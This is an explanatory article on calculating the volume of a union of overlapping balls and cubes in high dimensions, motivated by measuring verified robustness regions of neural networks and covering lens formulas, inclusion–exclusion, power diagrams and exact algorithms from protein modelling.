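# The volume of a union of overlapping balls in high dimensions, and its use for verified regions of neural networks

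## What is a verified region, and what does its volume measure?

A verified region of a neural network is a set of inputs for which a program called a verifier has proved that the network's output meets a stated requirement. A verifier usually works on one small patch of the input space at a time. It starts from a known example, such as an image with its correct label, and tries to prove that the network meets the requirement on every input within a certain distance of the example. These inputs form a ball or a cube. Repeating this around many examples produces many verified patches, and the verified region is their union.

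The natural measure of such a region's size is its volume, in as many dimensions as the network has inputs. A textbook formula gives the volume of one ball. The volume of a union of overlapping balls is much harder to compute, because adding up the individual volumes counts the shared parts more than once, and an image classifier has hundreds or thousands of input dimensions. This is a general geometry problem, and neural network verification is one of its current applications.

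### A network, a requirement and a radius

A neural network here is a function f: R^d → R^k that takes a list of d numbers, the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space, and returns a list of k numbers. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a point in d = 784 dimensions, with one brightness value per coordinate. A digit classifier has k = 10 outputs, one score per digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score.

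The usual requirement is local robustness. Take an input x₀ with label y₀, and a radius r (most papers write ε). In the formulation of *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), the network is locally robust at x₀ if

arg max_j f(x)_j = y₀ for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r.

In words: however one alters the input, the label stays the same as long as the alteration is no larger than r.

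The meaning of "no larger than r" depends on how one measures distance. With ordinary straight-line distance, the squares of the coordinate changes may add up to at most r², so the permitted inputs form a Euclidean ball. Alternatively, each coordinate may change by up to r independently of the others, which gives a cube of side 2r with its edges parallel to the axes. Mathematicians call this cube an ℓ∞ ball, and Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) call it an ε-cube in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*.

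Verifiers mostly work with cubes. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) says that the "vast majority" of work on local robustness uses them. A cube is convenient because it sets a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate, and a program can carry these limits through a network layer by layer. Euclidean balls come mainly from a different technique, randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote.

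Testing points inside the cube, however many, cannot prove the requirement. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) tested a claim about a two-input network's output over a region by evaluating the network on a grid of 40,401 points, and found no violation. An exact solver then found one in a band 0.0006 wide that ran between grid points 0.002 apart.

A verifier therefore has to reason about all the points at once. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the common procedure for networks made of ReLU neurons, which pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The verifier computes bounds on what each neuron can output over the whole cube and stops if those bounds rule out a violation. Otherwise, it picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one with the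 neuron on and one with it off, then tightens the bounds in each case and keeps splitting until it finds a violating input or has eliminated every case. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the problem is NP-complete, so a run can exceed its time limit. The possible outcomes are therefore a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) sets out.

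A verifier checks one radius at a time, so researchers use binary search to find a verified radius. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes this search as an important application of verification. If a cube contains no violation, then no smaller cube around the same centre does either, so each answer discards one side of the remaining interval. A proof at radius r raises the lower limit to r, and a counterexample lowers the upper limit. Uddin and colleagues bound the number of verifier runs by 2 + ⌈log₂(R/τ)⌉, where R is the largest radius considered and τ is the desired precision. For R = 1 and τ = 0.001, that is at most 12 runs.

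Even twelve runs of the verifier may take too long. Elsaleh and colleagues tried to determine the radius around each of 1,000 MNIST test images, to a precision of 0.001, for a fully connected network. The ordinary search finished within the time limit for 160 images, and their faster method for 185. If a search doesn't finish, any radius at which the verifier has already produced a proof remains valid. Some verifiers are faster but less precise, and fail to prove that some safe cubes are safe. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) points out that with these verifiers, the search can only find an underestimate of the true radius. A verified ball, meaning a ball or cube on which a verifier has proved the requirement, is therefore often smaller than the largest safe ball around the same centre.

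### Why verified balls may be joined

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) writes the goal of verification as an inclusion. The verifier has to show that the ball lies inside P, the set of all inputs at which the requirement holds. If two balls each lie inside P, their union does too, so it needs no further verification. Uddin and colleagues state this as a proposition for any number of regions, and they note that P itself is the largest region that can be certified. A verified region, the union of all verified balls for one requirement, approximates P from within.

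All the balls in a verified region must satisfy the same requirement. Cubes around two different images of a 3 do, since the network is proved to output "3" throughout both. A cube around an image of a 7 has a different requirement, and if the proofs are sound, it cannot overlap either of the first two, because the network gives each point only one label. The verified regions of the ten digits are therefore disjoint, so their volumes can be added without correction, and double counting can arise only among balls with the same label.

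The proofs behind a verified region may be unsound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists incorrect results or missing counterexamples for 8 of the 13 competing tools. One unfinished newcomer accounts for 955 of the 1,135 cases, and the winning tool for one. The tally includes both false proofs and violations that a tool reported but failed to demonstrate, so it overstates the risk to a verified region, though some risk remains. A proof may also assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed program rounds. For their small models, Uddin and colleagues put the difference at about 10^-13, and they proved some of their claims again with a safety margin larger than that.

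If two verified cubes with different labels overlap, at least one of the proofs is wrong. Anyone with a list of the cubes can check for this with little computation, because two cubes overlap exactly when their centres differ by no more than the sum of their radii in every coordinate.

### The volume of one ball and one cube

A Euclidean ball of radius r in d dimensions has the volume

π^(d/2) · r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1),

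and a cube of side 2r has the volume (2r)^d. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions: for even d, Γ(d/2 + 1) is just (d/2)!, so that in two dimensions the formula reduces to the familiar πr². The same radius gives very different volumes for the two shapes as d grows.

| Dimension d | Ball with r = 1 | Cube with r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.14 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.19 | 8 |
| 10 | 2.55 | 1,024 |
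| 784 (an MNIST image) | about 10^-653 | about 10^236 |

The unit ball's volume shrinks because the squares of all d coordinates must sum to at most 1, so each added coordinate leaves less room for the others. In the formula, going from d − 2 to d dimensions multiplies this volume by 2π/d, which is less than 1 from d = 7 onwards and keeps falling.

The figure 10^-653 is easy to overinterpret by itself. In an article on high-dimensional balls, Brian Hayes questioned whether volumes can be compared across dimensions, since square centimetres and cubic centimetres are different units. He proposed the unit cube as a common standard because its volume is 1 in every dimension. A letter to the editors in American Scientist's *Multidimensional Mind Benders* (2012) objects that this choice begs the question. The dispute matters little for a single network, where d is fixed and all the volumes have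 the same unit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the space of all possible images is a unit cube, with volume 1. A Euclidean ball in 784 dimensions needs a radius of about 6.8 to have the same volume.

The factor r^d causes more trouble in practice. Doubling the radius in 784 dimensions multiplies the volume by 2^784, or about 10^236, and an increase of only 1 percent multiplies it by about 2,400. The binary search finds a radius only to some precision, and for a verified radius of 0.05, an uncertainty of 0.001 corresponds to a factor of more than five million in volume. So the exact volume of the balls a verifier has proved can be a very poor estimate of the volume it could have proved with more time.

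*ANCER* (2021), which stretches the balls of randomized smoothing into ellipsoids, avoids such unwieldy numbers by taking the d-th root of the volume. This root is, up to a constant factor, the radius of a ball of equal volume. Ranking regions by this root gives the same order as ranking them by volume, and the numbers are easier to read. Programs generally store the logarithm of the volume because the standard floating-point format would round a number as small as 10^-653 to zero.

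### The question for many balls

Suppose a verifier has produced n verified balls B₁, …, Bₙ for the same requirement, with known centres and radii. The task is to find the volume of their union, vol(B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ).

The volume of the union is at least the volume of the largest ball and at most the sum of the volumes of all the balls. It equals the lower limit when one ball contains all the others, and the upper limit when no two balls share any volume. If all n balls have the same radius, the upper limit is n times the lower one, and where the volume falls between them depends on how the balls overlap.

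Researchers use volume to compare certificates around a single input. *ANCER* does so because an ellipsoid has no single radius to compare with a ball's. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also uses volume, for regions with more complicated shapes, and describes computing the volume of even one such region as "highly nontrivial", especially in high dimensions.

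The volume of a union of verified balls would help designers compare whole networks. A designer would like to know how robust a network is around every possible input, but verifiers that attempt this cannot handle networks as large as local verifiers can. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, people commonly estimate this robustness by checking the balls around a chosen set of inputs. The result is the number or percentage of those inputs that pass. The volume of the union would also measure how much space the verified balls cover. In *LEVIS*, Chehade, Li and colleagues (2025) assemble a verified region from many balls. They want large regions for choosing between models, evaluating robustness and operating control systems safely.

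Verifiers can also be compared. The annual competition scores them by the number of instances they solve, where an instance is one network, one requirement and one time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that the two leading tools in the main track of 2026 proved 1,982 and 1,947 requirements. This score is sensible for a contest on fixed problems, but it would be a poor one for tools that choose their own centres and radii, because a tool could prove the same requirement on a thousand nearly identical balls and be credited with a thousand successes.

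The same weakness makes the count a poor measure of progress in a search for safe inputs. Each new verified ball raises the count by one, wherever it lies. It raises the volume of the union only by the volume of the part that no earlier ball covered, which may be nearly all of the ball or none of it. Someone deciding whether to continue the search needs to know this gain in volume.

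## Why is the volume of the union not the sum of the volumes?

Two discs of radius 1 each have an area of π, about 3.14, so their areas add up to 6.28. If their centres are 1 apart, the discs cover only 5.05. They share a region of area 1.23, which the sum counts twice, and subtracting that area once gives the right answer:

vol(A ∪ B) = vol(A) + vol(B) − vol(A ∩ B).

Here A ∪ B is the set of points in at least one of the discs, and A ∩ B is the set of points in both. The same formula holds in any number of dimensions, with volume in place of area.

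With a third disc, subtracting the pairwise overlaps removes too much. Suppose the third centre is 1 away from each of the others, so that the three centres form an equilateral triangle. The three areas add up to 9.425 and the three pairwise overlaps to 3.685, which leaves 5.740. The sum counts the middle region, where all three discs overlap, three times, and the subtraction removes it three times, so the 5.740 doesn't include it. Its area is 0.705, and adding it back gives the true area of about 6.44.

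### Inclusion–exclusion and its number of terms

The same pattern of adding and subtracting works for n balls:

vol(B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ) = (all single volumes) − (all overlaps of two) + (all overlaps of three) − … ± (the overlap of all n).

The inclusion–exclusion formula adds the volumes of the single balls, subtracts the volumes of the overlaps of two, adds those of the overlaps of three, and so on. This counts each point in the union exactly once. A point that lies in exactly k of the balls contributes k times to the sum of single volumes, once for each pair of those k balls to the sum of overlaps of two, and so on. For k = 4, the total is 4 − 6 + 4 − 1 = 1. The total is 1 for every k ≥ 1, because the binomial theorem expands (1 − 1)^k, which is 0, into 1 minus this total.

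The inclusion-exclusion formula has one term for every non-empty group of balls, so n balls give up to 2^n − 1 terms. That is 1,023 terms for 10 balls, 1,073,741,823 for 30, and about 10^301 for 1,000. The full formula is therefore unusable for 1,000 balls, although groups with no common point contribute nothing and a shortened formula can leave out many of the others.

Rounding is a problem well before that. Sixty balls that nearly coincide form about 1.2 × 10^17 groups of thirty, and each group contributes nearly the volume of a whole ball. All these contributions have to cancel until roughly one ball's volume remains. Standard floating-point numbers carry about 16 significant digits, so the rounding errors can be larger than the answer.

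### The overlap of two balls

The overlap of two balls is the simplest correction term. Suppose both balls have radius r and their centres are a distance δ apart, with δ less than 2r. The plane halfway between the centres, perpendicular to the line joining them, divides the overlap, or lens, into two equal caps. ("Plane" here means a flat set of d − 1 dimensions, which cuts d-dimensional space in two, and a cap is the part of a ball beyond a plane.) Any point of the first ball beyond this plane is closer to the second centre than to the first, so it is less than r from the second centre and belongs to both balls. The same argument applies to the second ball. The plane is δ/2 from each centre.

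To find the volume of a cap, Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and colleagues (2026), in *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations*, slice it parallel to the plane. The slice at distance t from the centre is itself a ball, with one dimension fewer and radius √(r² − t²). Its volume is a constant times (r² − t²)^((d−1)/2). Adding up the slices from t = δ/2 to t = r gives the cap. Two caps make the lens, and two half-balls make the ball, so the share of one ball that lies in the lens is

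share = ∫ from δ/2 to r of (r² − t²)^((d−1)/2) dt, divided by the same integral from 0 to r.

The substitution u = 1 − t²/r² turns this ratio into a standard function:

share = I_x((d+1)/2, 1/2), with x = 1 − δ²/(4r²).

Here I is the regularised incomplete beta function. I_x(a, b) is the fraction of the area under the curve u^(a−1) · (1 − u)^(b−1), for u between 0 and 1, that lies to the left of x. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) defines the function as this ratio of integrals, and common statistics packages include it. The share is 0 when the balls only touch (δ = 2r, x = 0) and 1 when they coincide (δ = 0, x = 1). In three dimensions, the share simplifies to 1 − 3δ/(4r) + δ³/(16r³).

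*Generalized prolate spheroidal functions* (2018) contains the same formula for balls of radius 1. The formula in *Covering of high-dimensional cubes and quantization* (2020) looks different because it is derived by subtracting a cone from a sector of the ball. The first parameter of its beta function is (d−1)/2, and the cone appears as a separate term. Both versions give the same volume, but using the parameter from one in the other gives a wrong answer.

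Verified balls usually have unequal radii, since the verifier finds a different one around each example. With radii r₁ and r₂, the lens still consists of two caps on either side of a plane, but the plane moves away from the midpoint. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues give its distances from the two centres as

c₁ = (δ² + r₁² − r₂²)/(2δ) and c₂ = (δ² + r₂² − r₁²)/(2δ).

A cap cut off by a plane at distance c from the centre of a ball with radius r and volume V has volume ½ · V · I_x((d+1)/2, 1/2), now with x = 1 − c²/r². If one of the two distances is negative, the centre of that ball lies inside its cap, so the cap is larger than half the ball and has volume V minus this expression. These formulas apply when δ lies between |r₁ − r₂| and r₁ + r₂. If δ is larger, the balls share no volume. If it is smaller, the larger ball contains the smaller one, so the overlap is the whole smaller ball.

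The formula is used in otherwise unrelated fields. Solyanik (2026), in *On the Central Maximal Function in R^n*, derives it for a problem about averages over balls. Yıldırım and Kucherenko (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Sampling of Feasible Regions Represented by R-Functions*, test a sampling method on two overlapping balls because they can use the formula to calculate the true volume of the union and compare it with their result.

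### Why the overlap almost vanishes in high dimensions

For a fixed ratio of δ to r, the share falls as the dimension grows.

| Dimension d | Share at δ = 0.1r | Share at δ = r |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.936 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.925 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.62 | about 10^-7 |
| 784 (an MNIST image) | 0.16 | about 10^-50 |

At δ = r, the centre of each ball lies on the surface of the other. Two such balls share almost a third of their volume in three dimensions, but practically none in 784. Even at δ = 0.5r, where each centre is well inside the other ball, they share only about 10^-12 of their volume in 784 dimensions.

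The integral in the numerator of the formula for the share covers only the slices of a ball that are more than δ/2 from its centre. Cutting a slab of thickness δ out of the middle of one ball and pushing the two remaining pieces together therefore produces the lens. The lens is small whenever the slab holds most of the ball's volume, and in high dimensions even a thin slab does.

The reason is that the coordinates of a typical point are small. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues calculate that the squared distance of a ball's points from its centre averages r² · d/(d+2). This is the sum of d squared coordinates, so by symmetry each averages r²/(d+2). When d is large, a typical coordinate is therefore about r/√d in size, or r/28 for an MNIST image. The axes can point in any direction, so one of them can run along the line between the two centres. A typical point is then only about r/28 from the plane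 that passes through the ball's centre perpendicular to that line, and 99.5 percent of the ball lies within r/10 of the plane.

Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball also lies close to its surface. A point can be near the surface and near many planes through the centre at the same time. In 784 dimensions, a point whose coordinates all have size r/28 is at distance r from the centre, but only r/28 from each of the 784 planes that pass through the centre perpendicular to an axis.

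Overlap is thus substantial only when δ is of the order of r/√d. In 784 dimensions, the share is about 0.62 at δ = r/√d, 0.32 at twice that distance and 0.05 at four times. *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited* (2016), an analysis of a randomized learning algorithm, proves that at δ = 2r/√d the share is at least 1/(8√(6π)), or about 0.029, in every dimension from 2 upwards. The actual share at this distance is much larger, rising from 0.18 in two dimensions towards 0.32 as the dimension grows. Balls in high dimensions can therefore overlap heavily, but their centres have to be much closer together than a drawing of two discs would suggest.

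The same effect weakens a guarantee that Lew, Janson and colleagues prove in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (2021) for a method of checking neural network controllers. The method runs the controlled system from random starting points and draws a padded boundary around the results. The number of samples it needs depends on how likely a random input is to land near any given point on the boundary of the input set. Lew and colleagues bound this probability from below using the lens between a larger ball and a small one centred on its surface. If the small radius is a tenth of the large one, the lens takes up 48 percent of the small ball in three dimensions, but only 8 percent in 784. The smaller the lens, the more samples the guarantee requires. Their own controller has just two inputs, so the effect on their guarantee is slight.

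### Cubes overlap differently

The calculation for cubes needs no special functions. Take two cubes of side 2r whose centres differ by δ_j in coordinate j. Along that coordinate, the cubes occupy two intervals of length 2r, and these have a stretch of 2r − |δ_j| in common. The overlap of the cubes is a box with these stretches as its sides. Dividing its volume by that of one cube gives

share = the product over all coordinates of (1 − |δ_j|/(2r)),

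provided that no |δ_j| exceeds 2r. If one does, the cubes are disjoint.

The overlap of two equal cubes depends on the direction of the shift between them as well as its length, whereas for balls only the length matters. Cubes of side 2r shifted by r along one axis share half their volume in any dimension, because they still overlap fully along every other axis. If the shift is r along every axis, they share only 2^-d of their volume, which is about 10^-236 for an MNIST image.

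The second shift is also much longer in a straight line, so a fairer comparison uses shifts of equal length. Suppose the centres are a straight-line distance r apart in 784 dimensions. Two balls share about 10^-50 of their volume, whatever the direction of the shift. Two cubes share half of their volume if the whole difference is in one pixel, but only about 7 × 10^-7 if it is spread evenly, so that every pixel differs by r/28.

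Since 1 − z is never more than e^(−z), the product implies that two cubes share at most a fraction exp(−S/(2r)) of their volume, where S is the sum of all the coordinate differences. Small differences in many pixels therefore add up. For example, a verifier might prove a requirement on cubes with r = 0.05 around two images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. If the images differ by a single step in every pixel, the cubes share only about 2 × 10^-14 of their volume, even though hardly anyone would notice the difference between the images.

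### When the sum is good enough

When balls overlap, the sum of their volumes is larger than the volume of their union because it counts shared regions more than once. The excess is at most the total volume of all pairwise overlaps, since a point in k balls is counted k − 1 extra times and lies in at least k − 1 pairwise overlaps. For n balls of equal radius, if each pairwise overlap is at most a fraction s of a ball's volume, the excess is at most (n − 1) · s/2 of the sum.

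For a moderate number of well-separated balls in high dimensions, the sum of the volumes exceeds the volume of the union by very little. If 100 balls of equal radius r in 784 dimensions have centres at least 0.3r apart, each pair shares at most 2.4 × 10^-5 of a ball's volume, so the excess is at most 0.12 percent of the sum. Adding up the volumes is then accurate enough for almost any purpose, even if all 100 balls intersect one another. Testing only whether two balls intersect, by comparing the distance δ between their centres with r₁ + r₂, is therefore a poor guide to how much volume they share. The intersection can matter for other reasons, for instance because it allows a path from one centre to the other within the verified region.

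For 100,000 balls, the same separation gives no useful bound on the excess. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of n, so the limit rises to 120 percent of the sum.

The approximation fails with far fewer balls when their centres nearly coincide. For a thousand copies of one ball, the sum is a thousand times too large. In high dimensions, the centres have to be very close for this to happen. Two balls of radius r share 99 percent of their volume in three dimensions if their centres are about 0.013r apart, but in 784 dimensions the distance must be about 0.0009r. Cubes can overlap this much with their centres further apart, if the centres differ in only a few pixels.

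The sum can also be accurate just because one ball is larger than the rest, but it is then less useful. In 784 dimensions, a ball whose radius is 5 percent smaller than another's has about 3 × 10^-18 of its volume. If nine of ten balls have radii at least 5 percent smaller than the tenth's, the sum and the volume of the union agree to within one part in 10^16, even if the largest ball contains the other nine. Both numbers are practically the volume of the largest ball and give no information about the rest.

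For networks with few inputs, such as the two-input controller of Lew and colleagues, the correction for overlap is rarely negligible. When two discs of equal size have centres one radius apart (δ = r), the sum of their areas is about 24 percent larger than the area of their union.

Pairwise overlaps can also be misleading in high dimensions. Suppose a ball of radius r is centered at the origin in 784 dimensions and surrounded by 1,568 others of the same radius, shifted by r/7 in both directions along each axis. The central ball shares only about 5 percent of its volume with any one of them. A shifted ball contains every point of the central ball whose coordinate along its axis is at least r/14 in the direction of the shift. A typical point of the central ball has about 35 coordinates with absolute value at least r/14, so it lies in about 35 of the shifted balls. Together the shifted balls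 cover practically all of the central ball, so removing it would leave the volume of the union almost unchanged.

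## How is the volume calculated exactly, and what does that cost as the dimension grows?

Inclusion–exclusion can take up to 2^n − 1 terms for n balls. An alternative is to divide the union into parts that don't overlap and add up their volumes, but a poor division can have just as many parts. *On the Poisson Follower Model* (2023), which uses the volumes of unions to calculate certain probabilities, groups the points of a union by exactly which balls contain them, so k balls can give 2^k − 1 parts. A power diagram divides the union into at most one part per ball.

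### Dividing the union with a power diagram

The power distance from a point x to a ball with centre cᵢ and radius rᵢ is

pᵢ(x) = ‖x − cᵢ‖² − rᵢ².

A point's power distance to a ball is negative inside the ball, zero on its surface and positive outside. The power diagram assigns each point to the ball with the smallest power distance, and the points assigned to ball i form its cell.

Each cell is convex and has flat sides. Multiplying out pᵢ and pⱼ produces the term ‖x‖² in both, and it cancels in the difference:

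pᵢ(x) − pⱼ(x) = 2x·(cⱼ − cᵢ) + a constant.

The points with equal power distances to two balls therefore form a plane perpendicular to the line through the centres. If the surfaces of the balls meet, this plane contains the points where they meet, because both power distances are zero there. This is the plane that splits the lens into two caps. The cell of ball i is bounded by up to n − 1 such planes and lies on the side of each where the power distance to ball i is smaller, so it is convex.

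The simpler rule of assigning each point to the nearest centre also gives flat boundaries, but it fails when the radii differ, because a point can be nearest to the centre of a small ball that doesn't contain it and still lie inside a larger ball. Subtracting the radius from the distance, without squaring either, solves that problem but makes the boundaries curved.

Within its own cell, a ball contains everything that any other ball covers. Suppose a point x in the cell of ball i also lies in ball j. Then pⱼ(x) is at most zero, and pᵢ(x) is no larger than pⱼ(x), so x lies in ball i too. The part of the union inside cell i is therefore just the part of ball i inside cell i, or its piece for short. The cells fill the whole space and meet only along planes, which have no volume, so

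vol(B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ) = vol(piece 1) + … + vol(piece n).

The rule also works when one ball lies entirely within another. The dividing plane then misses the smaller ball, whose piece is empty and adds nothing to the sum.

For two discs of radius 1 with centres 1 apart, the dividing line runs halfway between the centres. It cuts a cap of area 0.614 off each disc, leaving two pieces of area 2.527 each. Their total area is 5.05, which equals the sum of the two discs' areas minus the area of their overlap.

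Adding a third disc so that the centres form an equilateral triangle of side 1 gives a union of three equal pieces that meet in the middle of the triangle. Straight cuts from a disc's centre divide its piece into a half-disc of area π/2 and two triangles of area 0.289 each. Each piece therefore has area 2.148, and the union has area 6.44, as before. The six triangles fit together into one equilateral triangle of side 2, with a half-disc on each side, so the exact area is √3 + 3π/2.

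### Which terms of inclusion–exclusion are necessary

The power diagram also makes it possible to leave out many terms of the inclusion–exclusion formula, as Edelsbrunner proved in *The Union of Balls and Its Dual Shape* (1995). The dual complex is the list of all groups of balls whose pieces share a common point. Summing over these groups alone gives the correct volume:

vol(B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ) = the sum, over all groups T in the dual complex, of (−1)^(|T|−1) · vol(overlap of the balls in T).

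Here |T| is the number of balls in the group. Each overlap is still between whole balls, and the pieces only determine which groups are included.

The three discs above, A, B and C, offer no saving, because their pieces meet in the middle and all seven groups count. Suppose a fourth disc, D, is the mirror image of C across the line through the centres of A and B. The pieces of A and B separate those of C and D, so the dual complex omits the four groups that contain both C and D: CD, ACD, BCD and ABCD. Discs C and D still overlap in a thin lens of area 0.181, but this lens lies inside both A and B, so all four omitted groups have the same overlap. The full formula subtracts its area for CD, adds it for ACD and BCD, and subtracts it for ABCD, so these terms cancel. Eleven terms remain: four discs, five pairs and two triples. The area of the union is 4π − 5 × 1.228 + 2 × 0.705, or about 7.83.

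The general proof turns balls into planes. For discs, raise each point x of the plane to the height ‖x‖², so that the flat plane becomes a bowl. The condition pᵢ(x) ≤ 0 then reads

‖x‖² ≤ 2x·cᵢ − ‖cᵢ‖² + rᵢ².

The right-hand side is the height of a sloping plane. A point belongs to disc i exactly when the spot directly above it on the bowl is on or below plane i, and the disc with the smallest power distance to the point is the one whose plane is highest there. The space above all the planes is a convex polyhedron. Its flat faces lie directly above the cells of the power diagram, its edges above the borders between two cells, and its corners above the points where three cells meet.

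If a point x lies in at least one disc, its place on the bowl is below at least one plane and therefore outside the polyhedron. The discs that contain x correspond to the faces visible from that place. By a version of Euler's formula for polyhedra, the number of visible faces, minus the number of edges between visible faces, plus the number of corners where only visible faces meet, is 1. Edelsbrunner illustrates this with a cube viewed from beyond one corner, where three faces, three edges and one corner give 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The shortened formula therefore counts every covered point exactly once. In the example with four discs, a point in the thin lens lies in all four, and the count is 4 − 5 + 2 = 1.

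In d dimensions, the same construction uses planes in d + 1 dimensions. In general, d + 1 planes meet at a single point, and another plane would pass through that point only by coincidence. Balls without such coincidences are in general position, and no group in their dual complex has more than d + 1 balls. Four equal discs centred at the corners of a square are not in general position, because all four cells meet in the middle, but an arbitrarily small shift of one disc removes the coincidence.

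According to *Inclusion-Exclusion Formulas from Independent Complexes* (Attali and Edelsbrunner, 2005), Kratky had already pointed out in the 1970s that replacing higher-order overlaps with lower-order ones can shorten the formula, but this is sometimes difficult to do correctly. In 1992, Naiman and Wynn gave a reliable rule that keeps every group of balls whose cells meet. The dual complex reduces the formula further by also requiring the cells to meet inside the union. Attali and Edelsbrunner show that no term of the resulting formula is superfluous, although some sets of balls have more than one such formula.

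In the plane, even the longer list of terms from Naiman and Wynn's rule is short. Shelley and Tartakovsky (2026), in *Union of Translates of a Convex Body*, give an example of 13 discs where this list has 59 terms and the full formula has 8,191. They also prove that n discs of equal size (n ≥ 3) never need more than 6n − 11 terms. For 1,000 discs, that is at most 5,989 terms instead of about 10^301.

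The formula for balls also holds for shifted copies of a single ellipsoid, because stretching space turns them all into balls of equal size. In three or more dimensions, however, Shelley and Tartakovsky construct smoothly rounded shapes for which summing over groups of cells that meet gives the wrong volume. The formula is therefore not guaranteed to hold for a verified region made of stretched or otherwise modified balls.

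Each remaining term still requires a volume calculation, and the lens formula covers only pairs of balls. Edelsbrunner derives a second formula that uses angles to avoid the largest groups, those of d + 1 balls. For the three discs above, it starts with the area of the triangle between the centres, 0.433. It then adds the part of each disc outside the triangle's angle at that disc's centre. Each part is five sixths of a disc, and the three together have area 7.854. Finally, it subtracts half of each lens, 1.843 in all. The result is again 6.44, without calculating the triple overlap. A variant of this formula measures an enclosed hole in the union, which is useful for proteins.

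### Atoms and cosmic voids

Most practical experience with these methods comes from three dimensions. Biochemists model a molecule as a union of balls, one per atom, and a protein may have thousands of atoms. *Computing the volume of the union of spheres* (Avis, Bhattacharya and Imai, 1988) gave an exact algorithm whose running time grows at most with the square of the number of balls, or O(n²). The algorithm builds the power diagram, and its main geometric step is to calculate the volume that a ball shares with a simplex, which in three dimensions is a tetrahedron. One can divide any flat-sided three-dimensional cell into tetrahedra.

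*Computing the Volume of a Union of Balls* (Cazals, Kanhere and Loriot, 2009) divides the pieces differently, extending the half-discs and triangles used above to three dimensions. A three-dimensional piece has flat faces, where it borders other cells, and curved patches, where its ball's surface is part of the union's surface. Joining each face and patch to the ball's centre gives solids with their tips at the centre. A solid with a flat base has volume (area of the base) × (height)/3, and one with a curved base has volume (area of the patch) × (radius)/3.

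The volumes of the flat-based solids can be negative. If two balls have very different radii, the dividing plane can lie beyond the centre of the smaller ball, which puts that centre outside its own cell. The volume of the solid on that face is then subtracted. In a protein complex with 2,731 atoms, Cazals and colleagues found 66 atoms whose centres were outside their own cells.

Rounding does the most damage when it changes one of these signs. A program finds which side of a face a centre lies on by calculating a number and checking whether it is positive or negative. If the true value is close to zero, a rounding error of one part in 10^16 can reverse the sign, and the program then subtracts a volume that it should add. The error in the result can be far larger than the rounding error. The risk is greatest at points where three spheres meet, because their coordinates contain square roots,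 which a computer usually cannot store exactly.

Cazals and colleagues guard against this with interval arithmetic. Their program stores a lower and an upper limit for each number and rounds outwards at every step, so the true value always lies between them. If both limits have the same sign, the number's sign is certain. If the interval contains zero, the program repeats that calculation exactly, with fractions and square roots in symbolic form. The final volume is also an interval that is certain to contain the true volume.

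They compared their certified program with an older one by McConkey and colleagues, which uses ordinary floating-point numbers. On six small sets of balls designed to be difficult, the older program crashed three times and gave a wrong volume three times. In one case it returned 480.66, while the certified program and a billion random sample points both gave 585.48. For the protein complex with 2,731 atoms, the certified volume was 64,101.95 ± 0.06 cubic ångströms, and the older program's result was about 8 percent too low.

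The certified program also processed all 58,898 structures then in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecules. The older program crashed on 104 of them, and in more than two thirds of the files it misjudged whether some atoms were at the surface of the molecule or buried inside it. Not all of the error comes from rounding, because Cazals and colleagues also found a geometric mistake in the older program, which always subtracts a triangle that it should sometimes add. The comparison therefore shows that an uncertified program can be badly wrong, but not how much of the error comes from rounding.

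Certification slowed the calculation about tenfold, to an average of 3,500 atoms per second. The certified interval for the volume is sometimes wider than one would like. For a structure with 91,013 atoms, the volume of the surface atoms was about 1.75 million, give or take 3,381. When the points where spheres meet were calculated exactly from the start, the uncertainty fell to 0.0014 and the running time rose from 27 to 43 seconds.

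Astronomers have a similar problem with cosmic voids, the large regions of the universe that contain very little matter. Schachner, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Refined, Reliable and Reproducible*, describe a program that builds each void out of overlapping balls and calculates its volume with ARVO, a software package that integrates over the exposed parts of the spheres. They tested ARVO on five balls arranged so that no three overlap, for which the lens formula gives the true volume. ARVO's relative error was about 10^-16, which is as accurate as ordinary floating-point numbers allow, while random sampling with 10^12 points reached an error of about 10^-7. The test shows how much more accurate than sampling an exact method can be in three dimensions, but it is an easy test because it has no triple overlaps, which excludes most of the configurations that caused trouble for McConkey's program.

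### The cost in higher dimensions

The size of the power diagram depends on the dimension, although its definition does not. For n balls in d dimensions, the polyhedron above the planes lies in d + 1 dimensions and has up to n flat faces. The number of edges, corners and other lower-dimensional faces can be of the order of n^⌈d/2⌉, where ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up. For 1,000 balls, ignoring constant factors, this gives the following numbers.

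| Dimension d | Faces, up to about | Time at a million faces per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^3 | a thousandth of a second |
| 3 | 10^6 | one second |
| 5 | 10^9 | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 10^15 | 32 years |
| 20 | 10^30 | 3 × 10^16 years |

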